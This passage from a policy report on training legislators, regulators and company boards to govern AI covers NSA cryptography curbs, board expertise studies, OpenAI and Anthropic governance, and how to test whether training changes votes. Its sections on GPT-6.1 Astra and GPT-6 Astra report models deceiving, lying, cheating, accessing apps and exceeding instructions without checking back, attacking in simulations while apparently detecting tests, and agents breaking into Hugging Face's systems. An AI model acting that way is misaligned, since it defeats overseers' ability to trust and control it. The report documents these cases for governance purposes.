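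The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, policy officials and technical specialists. The EU's AI Act lets the office demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and seek fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office needs people who can judge technical evidence well enough to defend a decision in court, and EU hiring rules make it hard to recruit from outside the EU.

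In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does voluntary testing. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, a small sum compared with Britain's funding. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls the National Security Agency, the country's code-breaking agency, the only federal body with the skills and staff to test the top models by attacking them. That seems a little unfair to CAISI, which has published evaluations of Chinese models, but it suggests that a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to do a lot of hiring under any of the three bills before Congress.

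The EU office would use its powers better with more specialists, and similar powers would give Britain's specialists more influence. Training the existing officials is still worthwhile in both places, because they decide which results matter and what the agency does about them, and ministers usually hear about tests from them. If an agency hires 50 researchers but doesn't train the officials above them, the researchers' reports may be excellent but go unused.

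### The NSA and the code-breaking models

The NSA already had both the specialists and a mandate when AI companies warned it in 2026 that their unreleased models were improving faster than expected at the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. Encryption depends on problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about this progress in private talks that began in the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption in common use, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

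The NSA asked the companies to pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, says all three did. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied.

On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affect some encryption now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the call, and *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026)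 quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning "quite rare".

OpenAI and Anthropic replied publicly three days later. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also brought forward the deadline for switching their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read this as resistance to curbs on American research. But on a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

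Within about six months, knowledge had led to a request, a public warning and changes to companies' plans, while Congress had passed no frontier AI law. The NSA already understood codes, because it has employed mathematicians for decades, and it could make its request in private, without a vote. CAISI received the same news. It belongs to the agency that sets federal encryption standards, but it is much smaller than the NSA, and its work with the companies is voluntary. The difference fits the idea that learning leads to action when the learner has the skill to judge the news and the authority to respond. But this is only one case, and responding to threats to encryption is so clearly the NSA's job that CAISI may have left it to the NSA.

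A fast response also isn't necessarily the right one. The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, and a weakness nobody else knows about is useful for breaking them. According to the Reuters story, the agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at important findings. Soghoian, Wyden's former fellow, told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

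Everyone in this argument understands the technology, but they disagree about whether foreign laboratories will find the same weaknesses anyway and how far to trust a spy agency with them. It is harder for anyone else to judge because the companies and the government have not said which codes are affected, and Johnson describes how online speculation filled the gap. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after NSA scrutiny. If so, the best-informed regulator in the country is learning things that most legislators never hear about.

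### What to teach, when, and through whom

These cases and the experiments on officials suggest teaching different things to different people. An organiser can use the table as a starting point, but nobody has tested the combinations in it.

| Who | What to teach | When | Through whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders and committee chairs | What current models can do, and which decisions only a leader can make | Before a new session sets its agenda | A respected member of the same party, with a neutral adviser |
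| Other legislators | What the bill would change, what a safety test can miss, and who will object | Shortly before a committee drafts or votes | Briefed colleagues from both parties |
| Legislative staff | How to read a test report and draft a duty that a regulator can enforce | Soon after they start, with regular updates | A short course, then a specialist in the office |
| Generalist regulators | What evidence to demand from companies, and how to spot weak evidence | When a rule takes effect, and after major model releases | The agency's own specialists |
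| Newly hired specialists | The agency's legal powers, and what evidence a court will accept | In their first weeks | The agency's lawyers |

It is easy to forget that technical experts who join a regulator need teaching too. A researcher who joins from an AI company may know exactly how a model fails but not know that the agency must give a company a chance to respond before taking action. She could lose a strong case by skipping that step.

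Legislators need to learn less about neural networks than most courses teach, and more about the decisions they make. Wicker's committee oversees the armed forces, so a session for him could begin with how an AI system might mislead a commander and end with a clause for the annual defence bill. A session for DeLauro could start with what it would cost to staff CAISI properly. The Brazilian mayors also learned about something they could order themselves.

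Training is harder to time for legislators than for regulators. A regulator can plan her training around the date when a rule takes effect. Members of Congress may show interest for a few weeks after an alarming event, as they did in September 2026, and by the time someone has organised a course they may have gone home to campaign. An organiser could prepare the material beforehand, agree on speakers from both parties, and keep a short list of votes and deadlines for the next session. In the week after an incident, she would then only need to update the examples.

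Regulators need to be taught more than once because models change, and so does the advice of specialists who hope to return to industry. An agency can reduce its dependence on AI companies by exchanging staff with universities and foreign regulators, and by having officials practise on real test reports. In one useful exercise, officials would read a company's safety claim and write a letter demanding the missing evidence. The agency's lawyers could then check whether the company would be legally required to answer.

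## Teaching company boards

On paper, few decision-makers are better placed than company directors to act on what they learn about AI. A director who doubts a company's safety claim can ask for the test results at the next board meeting, whereas a regulator has to write a letter and wait for an answer. If the chief executive refuses to supply the results, the board can dismiss him.

Boards hire and fire the chief executive and approve the budget. Some also adopt a safety framework, a written policy on which tests a model must pass and what happens if it fails. Directors decide whether to release a particular model less often than outsiders might expect. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes that decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most boards never face the question because their companies buy AI systems and only decide where to use them. A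 bank, for example, might decide whether to let software refuse loans.

Directors also serve different people from legislators. In an ordinary American company, they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, they could hardly have refused an offer so far above what their advisers said the company was worth.

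OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people the company affects and a mission written into its charter. But only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance, and a mission is much harder to measure than profit.

If a director of an ordinary company learns that its model might help a novice make a weapon, her duty is to ask how a disaster would harm the company. Lawsuits and lost customers could harm it a great deal, but the disaster would harm everyone else more.

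### Bankers on the board

The best evidence on expert directors comes from finance, because American law has encouraged companies to appoint financial experts for more than 20 years. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made listed companies disclose whether their audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the accounts, included a financial expert. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 requires large banks to have a risk-management expert on the board's risk committee.

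*Financial expertise of directors* (Güner, Malmendier and Tate, 2008) studied 282 large American companies between 1988 and 2001. When commercial bankers joined a board, the company raised more outside funding and its investment depended less on its available cash. But the extra funding went to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities, which are safe customers for a bank and have little use for a loan. Investment banks earn fees on bond issues and acquisitions, and companies with investment bankers on the board issued larger bonds and made worse acquisitions.

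These experts clearly influenced official acts, but not always to the shareholders' benefit. Geoffrey Tate told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that the data could not show whether the bankers were exploiting their board seats or just giving bad advice.

A later study suggests that the bankers' interests mattered. It covered nearly 2,500 acquisitions announced between 1999 and 2008 and counted only investment bankers with no conflict of interest, according to Carrier Management (2014), an insurance trade publication. When a company with such a director announced a deal, its shares did 0.8% better than those of other buyers, which was worth about $36 million to shareholders. The two studies cover different companies and mostly different years, so conflicts of interest may not explain the whole contrast. Companies also choose their directors, and one that already plans sensible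 acquisitions may recruit a banker to help with them.

### Bank directors before the 2008 crisis

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors, meaning those who do not work for the bank, took more risk in the run-up to the 2007–2008 crisis. This held for risk measured from balance sheets and from share prices. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), found that the link between expertise and poor results in the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

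The experts may have understood the risks well. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets, funded by $95 million from insured depositors and $5 million from shareholders. It can follow a safe plan or a risky one that is equally likely to lead to a good or a bad year.

| Plan | Value of the bank's assets afterwards | Shareholders are left with | Deposit insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $102 million | $7 million | Nothing |
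| Risky, good year | $112 million | $17 million | Nothing |
| Risky, bad year | $88 million | Nothing | $7 million |
| Risky, average | $100 million | $8.5 million | $3.5 million |

The risky plan is worse overall by $2 million but better for shareholders by $1.5 million, because somebody else covers part of the loss in a bad year. A director who knows finance will see this sooner than one who doesn't, and because she has a duty to shareholders, her better understanding leads her towards the risky plan.

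The study also cannot rule out that riskier banks recruited more experts because their business was harder to follow. The shareholder explanation does not account for every case either. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found that more financial expertise on the boards of 200 German cooperative banks was associated with more risk and no better performance between 2004 and 2009. Members own these banks and cannot sell their shares at a profit, so they gain much less from risk-taking. The researchers blamed overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on the boards.

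The owners of an AI company are in a similar position to the bank's shareholders, because they keep the profits from a powerful model while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. A course that taught directors what a model can do might make them more eager to release it, especially if the company chose the teachers.

### Cyber, climate and AI expertise

In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, considered extending the finance rule to cybersecurity and climate risk. It proposed that companies disclose which directors had expertise in these subjects, but dropped both requirements from the final rules. On cybersecurity, it accepted that managers do most of the work, and that directors with broad experience of overseeing risk can often supervise them without being specialists.

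Few boards have much AI expertise. Researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research reported in 2025 that only about a quarter of the large companies they studied had boards that were "digitally and AI savvy". The companies with such boards had a return on equity, a measure of profit, 10.9 percentage points above that of their peers.

That figure, too, compares boards that know about AI with boards that don't, so it doesn't show that teaching directors raises profits. Profitable technology companies find it easy to recruit directors who know about AI, which could explain the difference. Profit is also the wrong measure of safety. Banks with more financial experts on their boards did slightly better than other banks before the financial crisis, but they lost that advantage when it began.

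### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who removed him included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. They controlled the company through a non-profit whose mission was to benefit humanity, so they did not have to put investors first. The outside directors also held no shares. The board therefore had the knowledge and financial independence that most bank boards lacked.

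Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and was offering them jobs. Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The staff had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many also admired Altman, and the directors had given them almost no explanation for firing him. Any of these reasons could explain the staff's reaction on its own.

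Technical understanding seems to have played little part in the dismissal. Stokel-Walker recalls that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. That finding is not conclusive, because the reviewers reported to the board that replaced the old one, and OpenAI published only a summary. But Toner's later account also suggests that the directors' main difficulty was finding out what their own company was doing. She said that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors can make little use of technical expertise if managers don't tell them what is happening.

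OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal lasted only four days because the company was worth little without its staff. A plan for explaining the decision and a successor whom employees respected might have helped the directors more than further knowledge of AI.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and a bar set beforehand

OpenAI stopped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra without a boardroom fight, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not launch the model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn’t quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

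OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had expected a major improvement in how the model handled tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The news came a day before the company's developer conference, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

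OpenAI had been working on the standard for some time. In August it paused parts of its work on Astra over cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a pause in training while the company established alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the previous version, includes tests for deception in coding and for obeying restrictions. So the company had probably decided what counted as bad behaviour before it saw the new model's results.

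Setting the standard in advance changes the later argument about whether to release a model. Suppose a company decides in June not to release any model that hides a failure from the user in more than 2% of tests, and in September a new model does so in 3%. Without the rule, managers would weigh a one-point difference against missing a launch, and would probably release the model. The rule means that somebody has to propose changing it under their own name.

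A director can approve such a rule without knowing how a neural network learns, but she needs to ask how many tests the company will run. With only 100 tests, a model that actually hides 3% of its failures will pass by luck about 42% of the time. With 2,000 tests, it will pass less than 1% of the time.

The board does not appear in any account of the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal group assesses each model and advises the chief executive. Directors can do more when the standard is being set, by approving it and insisting that managers tell them whenever anyone wants to change it.

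A company that sets its own safety requirements can also loosen them. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system. The law now sets some of the requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles models that fall under the EU's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires.

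Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision, but that no private company should make it, since its rivals have strong incentives to rush. He also cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra, a model already on sale. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, though it often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

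The decision may also have been easier than it looked. After a year of incidents involving its agents, OpenAI had reason to fear another one, and it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, after a delay of only a few weeks. The case doesn't show whether the company would keep to the standard when doing so was harder.

### Who could stop a release now

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds.

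Many people sit on the boards of both OpenAI's foundation and its company, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and can observe the company's board but cannot vote. Both men can follow the technical evidence, and neither has a director's duty to the company's shareholders.

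Anthropic has relied more on keeping its overseers free of financial interest than on teaching them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Under the share structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, the trust holds a single share that has no economic value but elects a majority of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that another single share, held by the seven founders' company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November, and investors who buy shares there can almost never outvote the founders.

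| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The foundation elects all of them | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders control the vote on the rest |
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive or someone he designates | The filing does not make this clear |
| Who outside management could stop it | The foundation's safety committee | Possibly the trust, on terms the company has not disclosed |
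| Who oversees on the public's behalf | People who include two leading AI researchers | A health charity executive, a security expert, an economist and a physicist |

The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. None has made a career in AI research. Kahn (2026) says in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks, so they need to understand what they are told.

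The finance studies offer some support for Anthropic's approach, since disinterested bankers served shareholders better than conflicted ones. But a trustee who depends on the company for technical explanations has the same problem as a regulator who depends on industry for facts. The trust could hire an outside specialist to read the test reports with the trustees, which would probably help more than a general course on AI.

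Independence can also weaken over time. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He may have judged every question on its merits as a trustee, but a trustee who could later get a senior job at the company is not fully independent of it.

The trust can block important decisions under provisions that Anthropic has not published, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's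 *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. Novartis has to prove that its products are safe before it sells them, and Narasimhan's experience with that may be more useful to the committee than a computer science degree.

The trust could in principle replace most of the directors, who could then replace the chief executive. Anthropic's staff could still revolt, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and they could now see minute by minute, from a listed company's falling share price, how much money they were losing in the dispute. Public shareholders could sell their shares but couldn't vote to reverse the decision.

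### Article 4 and training for directors

Most directors oversee companies that use AI but don't develop it, and European law has tried to make such companies teach their staff about it. Article 4 of the AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who operate them have enough AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use the systems sensibly and be aware of their risks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one for governments and the Commission to encourage companies to provide the training.

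Article 4 was always a weak way to reach boards. It covered people who deal with the operation and use of AI systems on the company's behalf, so it probably didn't cover a part-time director who never uses the software. The Commission also advised companies that they did not have to measure what their employees knew, which meant a firm could comply by running a course even if nobody learned from it.

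Directors' associations offer voluntary training. The Australian Institute of Company Directors published a guide to AI governance in 2024, written with a university research centre. In the United States, the National Association of Corporate Directors has worked with Carnegie Mellon University on a certificate in overseeing cyber risk, a format that would also suit AI. These associations know what directors do and have no AI system to sell. But their members pay them, and they have little reason to dwell on harms that fall on people outside the company. They do not appear to have tested whether directors vote differently after the training.

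Directors would gain most from practising on a decision they will face. The board of a bank that wants software to judge loan applications could work through a case in which the system wrongly refuses 3% of good applicants overall but 9% of those from one district. Managers may report only the overall rate. The directors could decide what rate they would accept, who must tell them if the system exceeds it, and who can switch it off. They would finish with a draft resolution, and the next time a manager brought them a single average, they would know to ask how the rate differed between groups.

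## Planning a programme and testing whether it changed decisions

A programme director can plan teaching for legislators and regulators like the bank board's loan exercise, starting from the decision and working back to the lesson.

### Start from the decision

A programme planner begins by writing down one governance choice, its due date and the names of the people who can make or block it. The choice should be specific enough to plan around, such as "The technology committee votes on the reporting bill on 10 March" rather than "better AI policy". If a Speaker has already refused to schedule the bill, she should find out why before booking teachers, because a course for other members may waste money.

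She then talks privately with members and their aides to find out which of the five steps is blocked.

| Blocked step | What she may hear | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The member has never opened the bill | A 15-minute visit to the member's office |
| Learning | The member cannot say what the bill would change | Worked cases, with the text of the bill on the table |
| Belief | The member knows what testers report but doubts them | A speaker the member trusts, and the original test records |
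| Policy preference | The member accepts the facts but fears the cost to local firms | Other versions of the bill, with a cost for each |
| Official act | The member wants a change but has not acted | A draft, a deadline and a colleague who will co-sponsor |

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports a trial of a programme that starts by asking policymakers what they are working on. The trial randomised 96 congressional offices. Programme staff asked each treated office about its current work in child and family policy, then matched it with researchers who knew the subject. The other offices received publicly available research. Over six months, 23% more of the treated offices introduced bills that referred to research evidence. The two groups were equally likely to introduce child and family bills, so the programme seems to have changed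 how offices wrote bills rather than how many they wrote. The trial did not check whether the bills misused the research they mentioned.

Once the director knows what is blocked, she can choose the content, messenger, format and timing to address it. She should also give each participant a task to do afterwards, preferably one they can do alone, like the Brazilian mayors' tax letters.

### A plan for an incident-reporting bill

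Suppose a state House is considering a bill that would make AI developers report serious incidents to the attorney general within ten days. The state, the bill and the dates are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the decision? | The technology committee's vote on 10 March. Amendments close on 3 March |
| Who holds power over it? | The chair, who decides whether to call the vote, and 14 other members |
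| Which step is blocked? | For members, learning, since their aides say they cannot tell what counts as an incident. For the chair, policy preference, since she fears the cost to small firms |
| Content | Six incidents to classify, the firms the bill would cover, and the best case against it |
| Messenger | A lawyer from the legislature's own staff, with one engineer who favours the bill and one who does not |
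| Format | Thirty minutes in each member's office, then a 90-minute joint session |
| Timing | The last two weeks of February |
| Act | Each member marks up the definition of an incident, and the chair requests an official cost estimate |
| Measures | A private test in April, amendments filed by 3 March, and the committee vote |

Much of the bill's effect would depend on how it defines an incident. If it covers any unexpected output, a developer whose model answers 50 million requests a day would have to file 50 reports a day if one answer in a million went wrong. If it covers only events that injure someone, it would miss an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Members could work through both versions and write a definition in between.

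The engineer who opposes the bill might say that leaked reports would help attackers, or that companies would investigate less if they had to report whatever they found. These are serious objections. If a member hears them in February, she can ask for a confidentiality clause. Otherwise, she may first hear them from a lobbyist on the morning of the vote.

### What to measure, from a quiz to a vote

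Most organisers hand out a feedback form, which mainly shows whether people enjoyed themselves. Universities have tested such forms more thoroughly than anyone. According to *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, early reviews put the correlation between students' ratings and their learning above 0.4. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) pooled 97 studies that compared several sections of the same course and corrected for small studies' tendency to report large correlations. The correlation fell to 0.12, and to −0.06 in studies that adjusted for what students already knew or could do, so students learned no more from highly rated teachers than from others.

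Conversely, students can learn more from a course without liking it more. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups either to run an experiment and analyse their own results or to hear about it and analyse data supplied by the teacher. The students who ran the experiment knew more and were more confident afterwards, but were no more satisfied. Only 39 students answered the questionnaire, so the result is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the larger pattern.

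Other measures are more informative, and each has a weakness.

| Measure | Step it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Attention | Whether the member was listening |
| Quiz a month later | Learning | She may give an answer she does not believe |
| Forecasts of events | Belief | One good forecast may be luck |
| Private choice between two drafts | Policy preference | The choice costs her nothing |
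| Public statement | Between preference and act | Talk is cheap |
| Co-sponsorship or amendment | Official act | She may know the bill will die |
| Recorded vote | Official act | Party pressure, and too few votes to compare |

A programme needs several of these, because a vote alone cannot show that learning caused it. In one experiment in a state legislature, lobbyists who spoke to legislators' aides changed the legislators' public positions only if they took the aides out to dinner. An evaluator who counted only public support would mistake the effect of the dinner for the effect of learning.

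Researchers can also use public records to measure effects without surveying legislators. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) emailed short research summaries to randomly chosen state legislators on health committees for a year during the pandemic, up to 75 emails each. They then searched the legislators' own social media accounts. Those who got the emails produced 24% more posts about COVID-19 that used research language. Nobody contacted the legislators to collect data, so politeness towards the researchers cannot explain the difference. However, the method counted phrases and did not measure whether the posts were accurate.

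### Tests that do not reward agreement

ControlAI's conversion rate of about one in two could reflect understanding, trust in the speaker, or both. A test of understanding should let a participant who disagrees with the teacher get full marks.

In forecasting, events decide the score. Each participant estimates the probability of an event in the near future, such as any developer announcing a serious incident by 30 June. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

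The Brier score also rewards honesty. If she believes the chance is 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 90% to please a worried teacher, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, which is worse.

Brief training can improve these scores. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a lesson of under an hour during four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Trained forecasters scored 6 to 11% better than untrained ones. People who enter forecasting tournaments probably enjoy this kind of exercise more than most legislators do, and a small gain would be hard to detect from a handful of questions.

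Forecasting questions also need careful wording. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because both were already on the market. A legislator who had forecast a restriction that month would have been scored as wrong, even though the government had arguably done what they predicted.

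Another test is to hand participants a draft bill with a flaw that supporters and opponents can both spot. In the incident-reporting bill, the ten-day reporting deadline might run from the date of the incident instead of the date the company discovers it. A company that discovered an incident three weeks later would already have broken the law.

Medical journals have run similar tests on peer reviewers, the experts who check papers before publication. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported on 607 *BMJ* reviewers who received one of two kinds of training or none, and then reviewed papers that contained known errors. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes open publishing in the life sciences, trained reviewers were more likely to recommend rejecting the paper and found more of the major errors, but the advantage in finding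 errors had gone six months later. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may improve error detection slightly.

A test of whether legislators can spot flaws in draft bills should include some sound drafts, because a participant who objects to everything will find every flaw. The organisers should also repeat the test months later to see whether the benefit lasts, and schedule the course so that legislators vote before the benefit fades.

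Mehmood and colleagues designed a third kind of test for Pakistani tax officers. Half the officers would read a summary of a randomised trial showing that reminder letters raise tax payments, and the other half would read a study that showed only a correlation. The researchers predicted that trained officers would respond more to the trial than untrained officers, but no more, or even less, to the correlation. If training made officers readier to accept any study, it would have taught them to be agreeable rather than to judge evidence. Evaluators of an AI course could run the same test with two safety claims, one backed by thousands of attempts to break a model and the other by a company's assurance.

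### How many legislators a trial needs

Suppose 30% of legislators would support the reporting bill without a course, and organisers hope to raise that to 40%. They want no more than a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Statisticians call these 5% significance and 80% power. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

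where p₁ and p₂ are the two support rates, and 7.85 follows from the choice of 5% and 80%. With 0.30 and 0.40, the square bracket is 0.45 and the bottom is 0.01, so each group needs about 353 people.

That assumes everyone invited attends. If only 40% do, and the invitation has no effect on the rest, support among everyone invited rises by four points instead of ten. Because the formula squares the difference, the number needed grows about sixfold.

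| Share of invited who attend | Expected rise | Needed per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 353 | 706 |
| 90% | 9 points | 434 | 868 |
| 60% | 6 points | 960 | 1,920 |
| 40% | 4 points | 2,130 | 4,260 |

No American legislature has enough members for even the trial in the top row. Congress has 535 voting members, and New Hampshire's legislature, the largest of any state, has 424. A trial that included all 424 would reliably detect a rise only if it were about 13 points or more. In a chamber of 100, the rise would have to be at least about 27 points. The trial in the bottom row would need more than half of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators.

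The Brazilian trial resembled this bottom row, with a similar starting rate, similar attendance and a ten-point effect. Hjort and colleagues had 1,818 municipalities, fewer than half the number in the table. Their published margin of error implies that a trial like theirs would detect a true ten-point effect only about half the time.

### Making a small trial work

The easiest remedy is to brief legislators in their offices. Zelizer and the veterans' advocate did this, and each met about nine in ten of the legislators assigned to them. Raising attendance from 40% to 90% cuts the required sample size by four-fifths, and it would be much harder to get the same reduction by improving the lesson.

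A trial can also pool states. Scott and colleagues included every US state and territory, with 3,034 legislators in the group that received emails and 1,016 in the comparison group. They chose the uneven split because they thought it unethical to withhold pandemic research from more people than necessary. The trial was about as sensitive as one with 1,520 legislators in each group, whereas an even split would have put 2,025 in each. Pooling works for email, but states consider different AI bills at different times, so a pooled trial of briefings would have to measure an outcome common to all of them, such as whether a member sponsors any AI bill.

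An organiser can also get more comparisons from one legislature by teaching each member about some bills and not others. Zelizer (2018) did this in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, the published version of his first experiment. With 76 legislators and 16 bills, he had 1,216 pairs of legislator and bill, enough to detect an effect of about five points. An organiser could do the same in a session with a dozen AI bills, but would have to assume that a lesson on one bill doesn't affect a member's view of the others. That is less plausible for AI bills than for bills on unrelated subjects, such as a scholarship rule and a tax break.

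Organisers who want to teach everyone can draw lots for who goes first. For example, half the members could attend in February, before a March vote, and the rest could attend the same session in April. The comparison ends in April, so this design cannot show whether the effect lasts. It is safer to draw lots by office suite than by member because officemates talk. This reduces contamination but requires more members.

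Researchers should pre-register the study before any teaching starts, which means publishing the main outcome they will measure, the sample they will use and the analysis they will run. Without pre-registration, a team that tests eight independent outcomes has about a one-in-three chance that a useless course will appear to work on at least one. Pre-registration also commits the team to reporting a disappointing result.

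Because votes are rare, researchers can also follow the text of the bill. They can save each draft and have readers who do not know who attended check whether amendments fix problems on a list written in advance, such as the ten-day deadline. Crowley and Scott (2023), in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, tracked research terms in federal and state bills and found that it mattered which terms a bill used, such as references to specific study designs. Tracking terms can cover far more bills, but it is cruder, and readers with a list will catch more in an AI bill.

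### What a changed decision costs

Suppose a programme briefs 100 legislators on one bill. Preparing the material, having outsiders check it and paying speakers from both sides costs $30,000, and each briefing costs $300 in staff time and travel, for a total of $60,000. These costs are assumptions, but there is evidence for the effect of briefings. Zelizer said on the Niskanen Center's podcast that it took about 20 short briefings to win one extra co-sponsor, and that for every five members a briefing convinced, about three more followed a colleague in co-sponsoring.

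| Assumption about the effect | Extra co-sponsors | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| One in 20, as with the veterans' bills | 5 | $12,000 |
| The same, plus colleagues who follow | 8 | $7,500 |
| One in 100, for a contested AI bill, with no followers | 1 | $60,000 |

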